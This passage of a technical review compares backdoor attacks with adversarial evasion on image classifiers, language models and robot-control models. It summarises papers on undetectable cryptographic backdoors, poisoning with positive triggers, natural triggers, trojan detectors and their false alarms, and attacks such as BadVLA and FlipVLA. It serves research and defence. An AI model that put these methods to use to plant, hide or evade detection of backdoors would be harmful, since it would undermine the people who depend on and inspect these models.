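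The two constructions would also extend differently to more than two classes. In a ten-class version of the cosine network, each label's score could be a weighted sum of the same features. Reversing the features would reverse all ten scores, so the model would output the label that had the lowest score. An attacker with a copy of the model could predict that label but not change it. With signatures, the attacker could choose any of the ten labels, because the signed message would need only a few more bits to specify one.

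### Whether outsiders can do as well without the key

Goldwasser and colleagues also claim that their triggers need a much smaller change to the input than ordinary adversarial examples do. For an input with $d$ values, they put the size of the change at about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for naturally occurring adversarial examples. With a million values and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these sizes are about 4 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

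The comparison is limited evidence, because the $\sqrt d$ figure comes from theorems showing only that a random point is very likely to be within about that distance of a classifier's boundary. A particular model may have adversarial examples much closer to the original input, so the theorems don't show that outsiders need the larger change.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed this out to them. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over a capable evasion attacker, so in this case the sceptic is right that it is just an evasion attack.

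Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that also works the same way against both attacks. It runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the average is nearly the same for the original and altered inputs, whether the weakness is natural or planted. But the defender has to guess the size of the change, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

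### From two classes to many

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the signature backdoor for image classifiers with 10 and 1,000 classes. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where people can't see them. The message includes the number of the image's true class, and a valid signature makes the model output the class before it. This mapping is fixed, as it was in the digit network that added one.

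With a valid signature, accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. Ngo and colleagues report only accuracy, so these figures don't confirm that the labels followed the mapping. The published algorithm should misclassify every triggered image, so the program they tested may differ from it slightly.

The published algorithm gives the attacker more control than the experiment used. The model takes the class number from the signed message without checking it against the image. An attacker who wants class 4 could therefore sign a message giving the true class as 5, whatever the image shows. The attacker could choose any label this way, even though the design is presented as a way of causing errors.

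This backdoor is undetectable only to people who can query the model but not look inside it. It also requires the attacker to be able to submit unprocessed image files. One misplaced pixel was enough to disable it, so the trigger would probably not work on a printed sign. Ngo and colleagues also found that extracting the message and the longer of their two signature types could take about 26 times as long as classifying the image, which might make a user suspicious.

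*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to stay hidden from someone inspecting the weights of image classifiers used in practice. The attacker makes small changes to the final layers of a trained model so that they carry a signal from the trigger to one target class. Random noise added to the same weights hides the changes. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the target label between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

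The proof relies on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random-looking data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. If this problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise added to its weights. The clean model's outputs must also be far enough from the decision threshold that the noise doesn't change its answers. The guarantee doesn't cover comparison with the original weights, so it is less useful to the attacker if the victim can get them from a trusted source.

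Choudhary and colleagues let the attacker choose a label in advance, but don't give the attacker exclusive use of the backdoor. The trigger is the same small change to every image, so anyone who has an image both with and without the trigger can copy it. An undetectable backdoor evidently may not stay secret once someone has used it.

### A key that makes different inputs look the same

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a key lets its owner do something nobody else can. In their construction, the owner uses the key to change an input while keeping the output almost exactly the same, rather than to flip the answer.

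The network first multiplies the input $x$ by a fixed random matrix $A$, which compresses $n$ numbers into a smaller number $m$, and then applies further layers $g$. The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and then draws a matrix that looks random but for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input,

$$g\big(A(x+z)\big) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax)$$

Adding $z$ therefore has almost no effect on the output. Someone without the key would have to solve hard lattice problems to find any two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, so it is larger when the first layer compresses the input more.

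The backdoor is also harder to detect than the cryptographic ones above, which a detector with unlimited computing power could in principle find. For this backdoor, when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the honest and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution, so no detector can do much better than guessing.

These guarantees hold only if training leaves the random first layer unchanged, the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much. The last condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, because reducing a large internal representation to ten scores discards information. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead trained a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, which a separate classifier can use.

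Another experiment tested how well outsiders could do against a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10. The key changed the layer's output by about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. The best of three other methods changed it by 0.03, nearly 200 million times as much, though the experiment was small.

None of this lets the attacker choose a label, and it may not cause an error. In an ordinary digital image, adding $z$ changes every pixel by one level of brightness, which people would hardly notice, so keeping the same output would be correct. The key could therefore work perfectly while the untargeted success rate stayed at zero. Bogdanov and colleagues had to enlarge $z$ to make the change visible in their pictures.

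The power is useful against systems that have to notice differences. For example, if a system compares files by their outputs, the attacker could make it treat an altered file as the original. Under the lattice assumption, an evasion attacker can't do this efficiently, so the backdoor gives the attacker an ability that evasion doesn't. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could also use the key to prove who trained a model, by revealing $z$ and letting anyone check that two different inputs give almost identical outputs.

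## Where triggers and adversarial examples overlap

One pattern can be both a backdoor trigger and an adversarial perturbation, although comparisons of backdoors and evasion usually assume that the two are different. An attacker can poison a model with noise that already fooled it, and a patch can push a clean model towards one label, as a trigger would. To find out how much of an attack's success comes from the backdoor, a researcher has to test the trigger on a clean model too. FFCBA's triggers, for example, worked more than a quarter of the time even without poisoning.

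### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies triggers by their effect on a clean model. A positive trigger lowers the clean model's loss for the target label when added to an image, a negative trigger raises it, and a neutral trigger doesn't affect the prediction. Most backdoor triggers are neutral. For instance, a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph won't make a clean model mistake a dog for a cat. The noise from a targeted PGD attack is positive by design, since each step lowers the loss for the target label.

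Which category a trigger falls into depends on the image, the target label and the model. Noise that lowers the loss for "dog" on an image of a cat may raise the loss for "truck". A positive trigger can also fail, since it may lower the loss for the target label without making that label the model's top prediction.

Huang and colleagues first train their own classifier on clean data. They take a small share of the training images, pick a random wrong label for each, and run targeted PGD on their classifier to push the image towards that label. No pixel may change by more than 5% of the brightness range. They return the altered images to the dataset with the new labels, and the victim trains on it as usual. To attack the finished model, the attacker runs the same PGD search on their own classifier with any label they choose. The attacker needs the training data but has no control over the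 training.

Clean networks already associate this noise with the target label to some extent, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen that association, whereas with a neutral trigger they have to create one.

### How much the poisoning adds

Huang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an all-to-one attack whose target was class 7, horses. They trained two clean networks of the same design from different starting weights, then used one to compute the PGD triggers and the other as the clean model for testing. For each kind of trigger, they also trained a network with 1% of the training data poisoned. The last column below is the difference between the trigger's success rates on the clean and poisoned networks.

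| Trigger | Targeted success on the clean model | Targeted success on the poisoned model | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (targeted PGD) | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 points |
| BadNets patch | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 points |
| Marksman | 0.63% | 32.77% | 32.14 points |
| Negative | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The positive trigger and the *BadNets* patch have similar success rates on the poisoned models. Nearly all of the patch's success came from the backdoor, but an evasion attacker could achieve three quarters of the positive trigger's success without poisoning the training data. Poisoning still made the positive trigger much more reliable, cutting its failures from about one image in four to about one in 1,100.

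The small figures for the patch and Marksman on the clean model are probably ordinary mistakes. A clean network of this type misclassified 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get about 0.6%. The negative trigger prevented these chance successes too.

Huang and colleagues describe negative triggers as untargeted PGD perturbations, but their formula raises the loss for the target label. Ordinary untargeted PGD raises the loss for the true label, which can move an image to any other label, including the target. The near-zero results therefore show that triggers work poorly when they push images away from the attacker's target label, but they provide little evidence about how well ordinary untargeted perturbations would work as triggers.

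Marksman's result is surprisingly low, given that Doan and colleagues reported almost perfect control, even when they used a finished trigger function only to poison data for a new classifier. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the poisoned images reach the model. In Marksman's own training, every image has a 10% chance of carrying a trigger in each pass. After 100 passes, the chance that the network has received only the clean version of an image is about 1 in 38,000, so it trains on nearly every image both with and without a trigger. In a poisoned dataset, each image is permanently either clean or triggered. Even with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned in this way, Marksman succeeded only 37.5% of the time across all labels. If Doan and colleagues also gave their new classifier freshly poisoned images in every pass, the results are compatible, and Marksman depends more on controlling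 the training than their experiment suggested.

How much poisoning adds also depends on how closely the attacker's own classifier resembles the victim's. Huang and colleagues attacked one type of network with triggers from four types, limiting the change to 8/255 of the brightness range, as is common in research on evasion. Triggers from the same type of network succeeded 75.5% of the time on the clean model and 96.5% on the poisoned one. With triggers from EfficientNet-B0, which has a quite different design, the rates were 40.9% and 81.6%. Poisoning added 21 percentage points in the first case and 41 in the second, so it helped most where evasion alone was weakest.

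### Positive triggers with many labels

The main version of Huang and colleagues' attack lets the attacker choose any target label. They compared it with *BadNets* patches, one for each class, on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. The table shows average targeted success over all labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Patches, 1% poisoned | Positive triggers, 1% poisoned | Patches, 10% poisoned | Positive triggers, 10% poisoned |
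|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10 | 99.32% | 93.13% | 100% | 98.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.71% | 98.53% | 99.60% | 99.92% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 23.6% | 85.48% | 94.25% | 95.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23% | 22.23% | 5.03% | 63.52% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, the patches went from 94.71% success with ten classes to 23.6% with 43 and 0.23% with 200, which is no better than guessing. (The paper's text gives 84.38% for CIFAR-10, but the pattern is the same.)

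As in the experiments by Doan and colleagues, having fewer poisoned images per label only partly explains why the patches worked less often on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Each patch appeared on about 50 images both in CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned and in Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoned, but it worked almost 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and only 5% on Tiny ImageNet. With the same 10% of Tiny ImageNet poisoned, using a different image warp for each class succeeded 50.4% of the time, so the network can evidently learn 200 triggers from this much data if they are the right kind.

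The success rate of positive triggers fell less because they use what the network learns anyway to recognise all 200 classes. The backdoor's contribution is harder to determine here than on CIFAR-10, because Huang and colleagues don't report how often the triggers worked on clean models trained on the larger datasets. The 22% success on Tiny ImageNet with 1% poisoning could be largely evasion. But success rose to 63.5% with 10% poisoning while the attack stayed the same, so the additional poisoned images must have added at least 41 points.

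Huang and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the labels correct, using PGD to make each poisoned image look more like its own class to the network. With 10% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% for the patches. On traffic signs it succeeded 39.8% of the time, and poisoning half of the training data raised this only to 42.9%.

Positive triggers make it harder to judge whether a defence has removed a backdoor. A repair normally counts as successful if the trigger stops working and the model still classifies clean images well. But even if a repair made a CIFAR-10 network identical to a clean model, these triggers would still work about 75% of the time. When Huang and colleagues applied a repair method called neural attention distillation, the attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 7.2%, but the repair also ruined the model,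 reducing its accuracy on clean images from 94.2% to 38.8%. Evaluations should therefore compare the attack's remaining success rate with its rate on a clean model, since zero may not be achievable.

### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker who can't poison a model can look for patterns that already act like triggers. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares planted and naturally occurring triggers in language models used as classifiers that treat every task as filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, the user adds "It was ___" to the text and counts a model's answer of "good" as positive and "bad" as negative. The user then fine-tunes the model on a few labelled examples, usually 16 per class.

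For the backdoor, Xu and colleagues used six rare words and trained RoBERTa-large, a published language model, to produce a fixed internal representation at the blank whenever one of them appeared. Shen and colleagues had used much the same method. For the evasion attack, Xu and colleagues did not change the model. They searched for short phrases that made it bad at guessing missing words in ordinary text, and found ones such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". These look like leftovers from web pages, and Xu and colleagues think the model learned false associations with them from badly cleaned training data.

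The experiments tested both kinds of trigger on six tasks, including detecting fake news and hate speech. The planted words succeeded 99.5% of the time on average, and the best set of five-word phrases found by search succeeded 49.9% of the time. Random five-word phrases changed the prediction about 18% of the time, so roughly a third of the searched phrases' success did not depend on the search.

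These figures are all untargeted success rates, and they overstate how well a single trigger works, because an attack counted as successful if any trigger in the set changed a correct prediction. The planted set had six triggers while the others had three, so the 99.5% for planted words is the combined rate for six words. Five of the six tasks have only two labels, though, so untargeted success on those tasks is the same as targeted success.

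The success of the natural phrases depended much more on how the victim built the classifier than the success of the planted words did. The natural phrases worked less well when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on more examples, whereas the planted words remained effective with 128 examples per class. Results also varied widely with the wording around the blank. In conventional classifiers, which use a new final layer instead of a blank, phrases from an adapted version of the search succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for random ones. But the phrases weren't specific to RoBERTa, and they changed the predictions of classifiers built on another language model, BERT-large, about 41% of the time.

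A simple filter removed any word whose absence made the text more predictable. On hate speech, it cut the five-word phrases' success rate from 51.1% to 17.9%, but the planted words still succeeded 87.9% of the time. It also lowered the classifier's normal accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Image models contain many natural triggers too. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 40 image models and 14 language models, all downloaded from sources they trusted. They found 315 "inherent backdoors", with at least one in every model.

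Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four conditions. The model must be accurate on normal inputs, the trigger must make it give the intended label, the same trigger must work on most inputs, and the trigger must not change how a person judges the input. Their definition applies however the weakness arose. In this report, a weakness that nobody planted is not a backdoor, and exploiting it is a form of evasion. Tao and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from universal perturbations because a backdoor has a target label and can involve more than small changes to every pixel. Only the wider range of changes is a real difference, since universal perturbations can also be targeted.

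To find these triggers, Tao and colleagues started with the general forms of triggers used in known backdoor attacks, such as a patch or a change of colour style. For each form, they adjusted the details to make the model assign images to a target label, with a penalty for making the trigger too large. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted ones. The search usually needed 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model.

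In one ordinary ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a language model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label to negative for about 90% of the reviews.

Some kinds of trigger occurred naturally far more often than others. In 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, patches succeeded 88.3% of the time on average, while warps like those in *WaNet* succeeded only 31.5% of the time. These averages use each model's best result across the five or six target labels the researchers tried, so they overstate what an attacker could expect for a particular label. The highest average, 99.95%, was for triggers that cover half the picture with content from another class. A person might well give those pictures a different label too, so it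 isn't clear that these triggers meet the fourth condition.

Tao and colleagues traced the weaknesses mainly to the training data. They trained three models on different random selections of 80% of CIFAR-10 and computed a patch for each. All the patches were mostly blue, and each worked 81% to 96% of the time on the other two models. Changing the training settings weakened natural triggers but didn't remove them. Architecture mattered somewhat more. Triggers computed on a convolutional network rarely worked on a vision transformer. However, a trigger computed on the transformer to make it classify dogs as cats worked 80.4% of the time on that model and 72.4% of the time on the convolutional network. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the convolutional network's triggers looked like random pixels.

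The US intelligence research agency IARPA came across the same problem in TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), states that models often develop "natural" Trojans by learning misleading shortcuts. For example, a model may always associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in a field. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger, and might not have to compute anything, since they could guess the shortcut by looking at typical training data.

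### False alarms

Natural triggers cause false alarms because many detectors search for any small pattern that works like a trigger, whether or not an attacker planted it. Neural Cleanse and other trigger inversion methods work this way. Tao and colleagues ran three such detectors on their downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, and two later detectors, ABS and Pixel, found 53 and 65. These are counts of triggers, not models, so they don't give a false alarm rate, but each trigger could lead a user to reject a model that nobody had attacked.

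Flagging only very small patterns doesn't solve the problem, because the natural patch in the ImageNet model was a fifth of the size of the planted one. Ranking the models by trigger size would make the clean one look more suspicious than the backdoored one. Neural Cleanse instead compares the pattern sizes that different labels need within each model, but natural weaknesses can make one label stand out in a clean model. They could also hide a planted backdoor if several other labels need patterns just as small.

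False alarms matter more when few models have backdoors. If one model in 100 is backdoored, and a detector catches every backdoored model but also flags 10% of clean ones, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Defenders can't easily avoid the problem by giving up trigger inversion. According to Reese and colleagues, it was arguably the most successful detection method in TrojAI, especially for larger models. The alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, worked less well as models grew.

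Whether an alarm is false depends on what the user wants to know. Someone investigating sabotage needs to know whether anybody altered the model, and a natural trigger is misleading evidence of tampering. Someone deciding whether to use the model in a car has good reason to reject it whether the trigger is natural or planted.

Defences that inspect inputs while the model is in use tend to let natural triggers through. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is blended with other images, gave reasonable protection against natural patches in only 4 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers resemble features of ordinary images, so blending obscures them, whereas a planted patch still dominates the blended image. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images containing natural triggers was more effective. In one CIFAR-10 model,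 it cut the success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 percentage points.

### Do evasion attacks find a planted backdoor?

An evasion attacker may unknowingly attack a model that already has a backdoor. Training on poisoned data makes a model very sensitive to the trigger, and PGD searches for directions in which the model is sensitive, so the perturbation it finds might resemble the trigger. An untargeted attack would then tend to produce the label chosen by whoever planted the backdoor.

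In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) made 10,000 untargeted adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images. On a clean network, the labels were spread about evenly over the wrong classes (an even split would be about 11% each). On networks with a *WaNet* backdoor, more than 40% of the examples got the backdoor's target label, whichever of the ten labels that was. The researchers saw the same tendency with other triggers, with traffic signs, and with all-to-all backdoors, where the most common wrong label was the next class.

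The adversarial examples also resembled triggered images inside the network. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between the two in the network's last convolutional layer. For *WaNet*, the average distance was 48.1 for examples made on a clean network and 15.9 for those made on the backdoored one. For a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the image, the average distance fell from 124.2 to 75.1.

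They support the finding with a theorem about linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values without any hidden layers. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed pattern $P$ to the image, and the classifier separates the clean training images by a wide margin. Let $r$ be the adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ the part of it that lies along $P$. As the margin grows, the theorem's lower bound approaches

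$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.38$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a random perturbation would typically have a ratio of about 0.02. The evasion attack therefore finds the trigger's direction far better than chance. But a ratio of 0.38 allows most of the perturbation to point elsewhere, so Mu and colleagues go beyond what the theorem guarantees when they call the two "very similar". The theorem also doesn't cover warps, which don't add a fixed pattern.

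Their defence provides some indirect evidence of this overlap. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on untargeted adversarial examples with the correct labels, and then on clean images. This reduced the *WaNet* trigger's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 12.8%. Correcting the network's response to adversarial examples would be less likely to help this much if they had nothing in common with triggered images.

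Two papers from March 2026 report different results. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the backdoor's target was one of the labels that untargeted PGD produced least often. With a *WaNet* backdoor on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of the images were classified as the target. Karayalçin and colleagues tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. On CIFAR-100, between 1.9% and 4.1% of the adversarial examples were classified as the *WaNet* target. An even spread across the 100 classes would give about 1%, so PGD showed some preference for the target, but it favoured certain other labels just as much. On CIFAR-10, their results were closer to the 2022 finding.

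The table compares the experiments with *WaNet* backdoors. The even share is what the target label would get if the errors were spread equally over all the wrong labels.

| Network and data | Untargeted attack | Even share | Share that got the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, CIFAR-10 (2022) | Settings adjusted for each backdoor | 11% | More than 40% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (2026) | Up to 8/255 per pixel, 20 steps | 11% | 1.03% |
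| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 (2026) | Up to 8/255 per pixel, 5 steps | 1% | 1.9% to 4.1% |

The number of classes can explain much of the transformer result. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that small changes to an image favor the backdoor's target class mainly in datasets with few classes. With 100 classes, an image has many more similar classes nearby, so a small change is more likely to move it into one of them than into the target.

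This doesn't explain the disagreement between the two ResNet-18 experiments, which both used CIFAR-10. One likely cause is the attack, since Mu and colleagues set the perturbation size separately for each backdoor. The main paper doesn't give the values. If they chose settings that brought out the effect, a standard attack may produce less than 40%.

The backdoors also differed in strength. The *WaNet* trigger worked 99.5% of the time in the 2022 networks but only 60.3% of the time in the 2026 one, so the newer network had learned a weaker response for PGD to exploit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 paper also found no preference for the target of a *BadNets* backdoor whose trigger worked 97.3% of the time.

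The networks were also trained differently. The 2022 networks were about 94% accurate on clean images. The 2026 network was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained for at most 20 passes through the data, and reached about 79%. A less accurate network probably confuses similar classes more easily, so an untargeted attack would have easier ways to change its prediction than using the backdoor.

The choice of target may matter too. Mu and colleagues tried all ten labels, whereas *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* always used class 0, airplanes. Most CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and any network may be more likely to misclassify an altered picture of a cat as a dog than as an airplane. The 1.03% figure is so far below an even share that something must have steered the images away from the airplane label. The paper doesn't report how often untargeted PGD produced that label on a clean network,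 a comparison that would show whether the backdoor had any effect.

The paper's explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and the backdoor's region isn't the nearest for most images. This is plausible but incomplete, because PGD keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps and may move an image well past the first boundary.

The type of trigger also affects the result. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the direction of the adversarial change inside the transformer with the direction that represented the trigger. For faint triggers such as *WaNet*, adversarial images classified as the target label had moved along the trigger's direction from the middle layers onwards. For *BadNets* patches, the similarity appeared only in the last layers, where it may just reflect the label that both kinds of image share. PGD can make only small changes to each pixel, so it can imitate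 a faint trigger but not a bright patch.

These results show that defenders cannot reliably detect a backdoor from the labels a model assigns to adversarial examples. A clean model may assign some labels more often than others, and a backdoored model may not assign its target label unusually often.

### Aiming an evasion attack at the backdoor

An attacker can also use targeted PGD to push inputs toward the backdoor's label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that this succeeded between 97% and 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 for three of the four backdoors, with the same limit on the change. The paper presents this as evidence that backdoored models have many "alternative triggers", patterns that look different from the original trigger but activate the same backdoor.

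Success doesn't show that the attack used the backdoor, as the paper acknowledges, because targeted PGD also works on clean models. The paper doesn't report how well it worked on clean versions of these networks, but Huang and colleagues reached 75.5% on a clean CIFAR-10 network under the same limit, using perturbations computed on another network. Perturbations computed directly on the clean network would probably have done better. For the fourth backdoor, whose triggers vary with the image, targeted PGD succeeded only 22.3% of the time, so a backdoor doesn't necessarily make the target label easy to reach.

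To direct the search through the backdoor, the paper adds a second goal to targeted PGD. The researchers average the network's internal representations of triggered images, subtract the average for clean images, and scale the result to get a direction $d$. The attack then looks for an image $x$ that maximises

$$-L(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

where $y_t$ is the target label, $\varphi(x)$ is the internal representation of the image, and $\beta$ sets how much the direction counts. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards a representation that has moved the way the trigger would move it.

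The guided attack reached 99.8% success on the CIFAR-10 network with a *BadNets* backdoor and 100% on the one with *WaNet*. But with the largest permitted change, it did not beat plain targeted PGD in any of the twelve comparisons on ResNet-18, even though it took ten times as many steps by default. Perhaps plain PGD already exploits the backdoor, or perhaps the backdoor is no easier to exploit than the network's other weaknesses.

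Measuring movement along $d$ doesn't settle this. The paper shows that moving along $d$ raises the target label's score much more than any other label's. An image that PGD pushes towards the target label in some other way may therefore also move along $d$, just because it has come to resemble the target class. Ordinary pictures of that class would be a useful comparison.

The same doubt applies to the paper's main claim, that defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor. After a repair method called BAN, the original triggers worked between 9% and 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the guided attack still succeeded between 74% and 87% of the time. The backdoor may have survived, or the repaired network may simply have been an ordinary undefended one, which a targeted evasion attack would be expected to fool. Deciding between these explanations would require the attack's success rate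 on a clean network, which is again missing.

Evasion attacks on images that already contain the trigger give clearer evidence of a connection. When Karayalçin and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on triggered images, the attack had to undo the trigger's effect before it could move them away from the backdoor's label. Between 20% and 50% of the images went back to their original class, even though on CIFAR-100 they could have moved to any of 99 labels. In the transformer's later layers, the perturbation pointed strongly against the trigger's direction for every type of trigger, and often even for images that ended up in a class other than the original.

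## Control over robot actions and generated text

An attacker targeting a ten-class classifier has at most nine wrong labels to choose from for any input. Robots and language models produce long sequences of actions or words, and almost every possible sequence is wrong. Making such a model fail is therefore much easier than making it do something specific, and an attack's untargeted success rate can be much higher than its targeted success rate.

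### How vision-language-action models work

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate". *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the output for a robot arm as seven numbers. Three move the hand, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, one of the first open-source VLAs, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and predicts the numbers one after another, as a language model predicts words. The arm then moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next action.

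A task can take hundreds of these actions. A single action rarely has one correct value, because a hand can reach a cup by many routes. Researchers therefore usually score whole attempts at a task. An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails the user's task, and a targeted attack succeeds if the robot completes a task the attacker chose. To complete the attacker's task, the robot has to keep adjusting as its movements change the scene.

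*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting these backdoors, compares three of them on one task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects. DropVLA lets it start the task but then makes it open its gripper. GoBA makes it pick up a "toxic box" that the attacker has placed in the scene and carry it off. Only GoBA makes the robot pursue a different goal, but all three backdoors cause failure at nearly the same rate. On ten long tasks, the backdoored models succeeded 94% to 95% of the time without a trigger and at most 0.4% of the time with one.

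### Backdoors that only disrupt the robot

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, attack the part of the model that processes the camera images. They start with a clean model and keep a frozen copy of it for reference. If $h(x)$ is the internal representation of an input $x$, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the frozen copy's representation, and $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger, the first stage of training reduces

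$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h(x_i)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h(T(x_i))-h(x_i)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the model's representations of ordinary scenes unchanged, and the second pushes its representations of triggered scenes as far from them as possible. The attacker then freezes the part of the model trained with these terms and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest never learns how to respond to the representations that the trigger produces, so the model's actions go wrong when the trigger is present.

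The attacker can't control what the robot does because the formula doesn't include an action chosen by the attacker. *BadPre*, the language model backdoor described earlier, damages a representation similarly. The BadVLA paper calls its design "targeted" in its list of contributions, but in its conclusion it calls BadVLA the first untargeted backdoor framework for VLA models and leaves targeted attacks to future work.

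*BadVLA* reports tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. With a small block of pixels as the trigger, the success rate fell from at least 95% to zero in every group. The arm usually started normally and then drifted off course as errors accumulated. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the behaviour of triggered robots into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and temporal drift, and the BadVLA attack seems to fit the first and third.

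The backdoor also remained after retraining. When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on a different group of tasks, the attack scored between 71% and 100% on the new group. As with the architectural backdoors, a backdoor that doesn't depend on any particular output can carry over to a new task.

Zhou and colleagues measure success with a formula that takes a clean model into account. Let $s$ be the backdoored model's success rate at the user's task and $\hat s$ the clean model's:

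$$\min\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{s_{\text{trigger}}}{\hat s_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{s_{\text{no trigger}}}{\hat s_{\text{no trigger}}}\right)$$

The first factor is the share of the clean model's successes that the attack turns into failures when the trigger is in view. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model performs worse than the clean model when the trigger is absent. A model that always fails scores zero, because the trigger doesn't cause its failures.

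This happened to a simpler attack in the same paper, which added the trigger to some of the training images and paired them with random actions, much as the dataset watermark used random labels. The resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger. Random labels did little harm to the image classifiers' normal accuracy, but a robot has to get a long series of actions right, so even a slight general loss of precision may make it fail.

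*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim without any training. The attack changes 68 bits in a finished model's weights, an example of the post-deployment tampering that Gao and colleagues listed as a sixth opening for backdoors. Some of the changes make one internal signal respond to a red mug, and the others amplify that signal until it disrupts the robot's movements. On two models and all four groups of tasks, success with the mug in view fell to between 0% and 9.9%, while success on clean scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

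Zhao and colleagues also tested the unaltered models with extra objects in the scene. On the Long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded 95.0% of the time on clean scenes, 77.0% with harmless distractors and 75.5% with the red mug. Nearly a quarter of the attempts with the mug would therefore have failed without any backdoor. After the bit flips, success was 2.0% with the mug and 71.0% with the distractors, so the backdoor responded to the mug and not to clutter in general. As a further check, they flipped 68 bits at random. This reduced success to zero in all conditions, so the attack score was also zero.

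### Evasion and backdoors on the same robots

*AttackVLA* tests six evasion attacks and three backdoors on three models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast) and measures their success in three ways. For attacks meant to stop the robot from completing its task, Li and colleagues count every failed task. For attacks meant to freeze the robot, they count the attempts in which the arm stays still throughout. Their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, is the only attack for which they count how often the robot carries out the attacker's whole sequence of actions.

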